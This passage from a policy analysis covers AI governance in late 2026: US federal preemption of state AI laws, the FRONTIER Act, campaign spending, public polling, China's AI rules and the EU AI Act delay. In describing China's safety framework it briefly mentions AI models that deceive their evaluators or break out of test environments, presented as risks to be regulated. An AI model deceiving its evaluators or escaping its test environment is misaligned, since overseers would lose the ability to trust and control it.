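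The best evidence that Trump would have refused a slowdown anyway is that he dismisses the danger of an AI takeover. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he told a conference by phone, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." A better estimate of the American lead would not change that belief.

He did not refuse every safety measure. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation. The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* reports that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett called Amodei's steps "pretty sensible". The White House hosted the voluntary accord two weeks later.

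### China as an argument against state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers despite the race with China. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that the company helped to pass all three laws, which concern transparency about safety procedures, tests and incidents. At least one leading developer evidently did not expect such requirements to make it lose the race.

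The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, and competition with China has been one of its main arguments. In November 2025 Trump warned that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced fifty state ones. His executive order of 11 December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has been less willing to override state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

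The administration also opposed a Republican bill in Utah that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House objected. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Publishing a plan and reporting incidents would probably take a large developer very little time, so this bill seems unlikely to have affected a lead of several months. Many such laws together might take more time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025.

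The industry would have reason to want a single national rulebook even if China had no AI companies, so correcting estimates of China's capability would not remove that reason. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued mainly that conflicting state rules were confusing and would be especially expensive for small businesses.

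### What Congress might accept

The main federal safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The very largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside verifier access to unredacted records at any time. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

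These powers would be awkward to use to carry out a pacing agreement with China. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk was imminent, so a one-year halt would take five successive orders. China's promise to slow down too would not be sufficient grounds for an order.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief architect has said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, so the bill's rules for individual models might not cover many of the strongest ones. The bill would also let officials raise the threshold, which would exempt more models.

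As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

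In January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so they would need support from at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 31 more votes in the House than the Democrats have, and 11 more in the Senate. A formal treaty with China would also need 67 senators, although a president can make less formal agreements without them.

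Restrictions on China have wider support. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, favour adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting it access to them. Support for controls grew after allegations that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China. A permanent ban might slow Chinese developers, but it would also take away one of the few things a president could offer Beijing in return for restraint.

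### Campaign money

Two funding networks fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Public First, which favours stricter rules and received money from Amodei, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so these results are a poor way to compare the networks' influence.

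In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, although Public First had outspent Leading the Future. Spending also does not reliably secure a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

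Political spending is probably more effective at stopping a law than at passing one, since opponents need to win at only one stage. It may also make companies' calls for restraint less credible. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Brockman's contribution to Leading the Future was about half that amount, and he dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million after employees objected. On 30 November he joined Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. One can want light regulation today and strict limits on superintelligence later, but a competitor deciding whether to trust OpenAI might give more weight to the donations than to an essay, because the donations cost more.

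### Whether voters would accept a slowdown

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said so, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

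Voters may still not accept falling behind. A poll the same month, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Both wishes could be met if the two countries slowed down together and the United States stayed ahead, but they conflict if China does not slow down. It would therefore help to ask people whether they would support a slowdown that China refused to join, and whether learning the size of the gap between the two countries would change their answer.

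The parties differ more on how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported another survey, in which 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. A Republican president may thus feel less pressure from his own voters than the national figures suggest. Still, because a majority of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, Trump could probably have defended a joint slowdown with China to the public had he wanted one, so his own veto looks like a bigger obstacle than public opinion.

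### Beijing's rules and its suspicions

China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some respects. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these companies may have to pass security assessments and file with regulators before launch. Regulators can also inspect their training data and algorithms.

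Beijing adopted these rules when its companies were behind and American chip controls had already begun, so fear of losing the race does not always prevent regulation. Economic goals did influence the rules. The final version exempted research and systems that companies do not offer to the public, which the first draft had not clearly done. The rules were also largely about political control of what chatbots tell people. They show that the Communist Party will burden Chinese AI companies for something it cares about, but not that it cares as much about losing control of a model.

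On 14 September 2026 an official standards committee issued version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses that danger. It names recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training. Binding duties mostly apply to companies that offer a public service, so they might not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally or releases for others to download.

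Only five of China's ten leading developers voluntarily published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal, which appeared two days before the framework, as a commercial and political manoeuvre. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes China Daily comparing the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The China Daily editorial also favoured cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone. The Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering" but, as Zhao notes, took no position on any particular way of pacing AI.

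The Global Times went further and presented Trump's refusal and Amodei's plan as two ways of containing China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down. He was at least partly wrong, since Anthropic later delayed its next training run.

Qi also cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That figure makes the two countries look almost level, but tests that September that measured the gap in time put even the best open-weight models more than four months behind. Xi's 2025 call to "face up to the gap" suggests that state media may be presenting a more flattering picture than Chinese leaders believe, though he said this 17 months earlier and was not talking about benchmark scores.

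Beijing might well have rejected Amodei's plan even with perfect information, because the plan combined pacing with tighter chip controls and a larger American lead, while Xi is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in AI. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if Washington wanted cooperation, China would want it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. A proposal for equal limits with no new restrictions on China would be a better test of Beijing's motives. If Beijing rejected that too, it would be more likely that its growth goals or its unwillingness to admit outsiders, rather than suspicion of containment, explained the refusal.

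Domestic interests in China can also favour restraint. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through overseas servers, and a Shanghai lawyer quoted by NDTV says security agencies worried about data leaks may crack down on these resellers. A crackdown could reduce distillation, as Washington wants, without Beijing having to admit that the American accusations were true.

### Brussels and the fear of falling behind

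The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its requirements set to begin in stages. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products would be postponed to August 2028.

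The Commission's most practical reason for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. That reason would have applied even if Europe had been leading the world in AI. But late standards cannot explain the rest of the proposal, which would also have reduced paperwork for medium-sized firms and ended companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. Those cuts are better evidence that concern about competitiveness mattered.

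Europe is behind the United States and China at the frontier, so that concern did not rest on an exaggerated view of American or Chinese models. Any mistake is more likely to be about why Europe is behind. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of digital regulation but also blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and divided markets. If those other causes matter more, weakening the AI Act would do little to help Europe catch up.

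The proposal also left the main duties on the most capable models in place. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 exceeds the Act's threshold but Kimi K2.5 does not. If fear of losing the race to superintelligence had driven the Commission, it would have had most reason to cut these duties. They may have survived partly because they fall mainly on American companies and so burden European industry relatively little.
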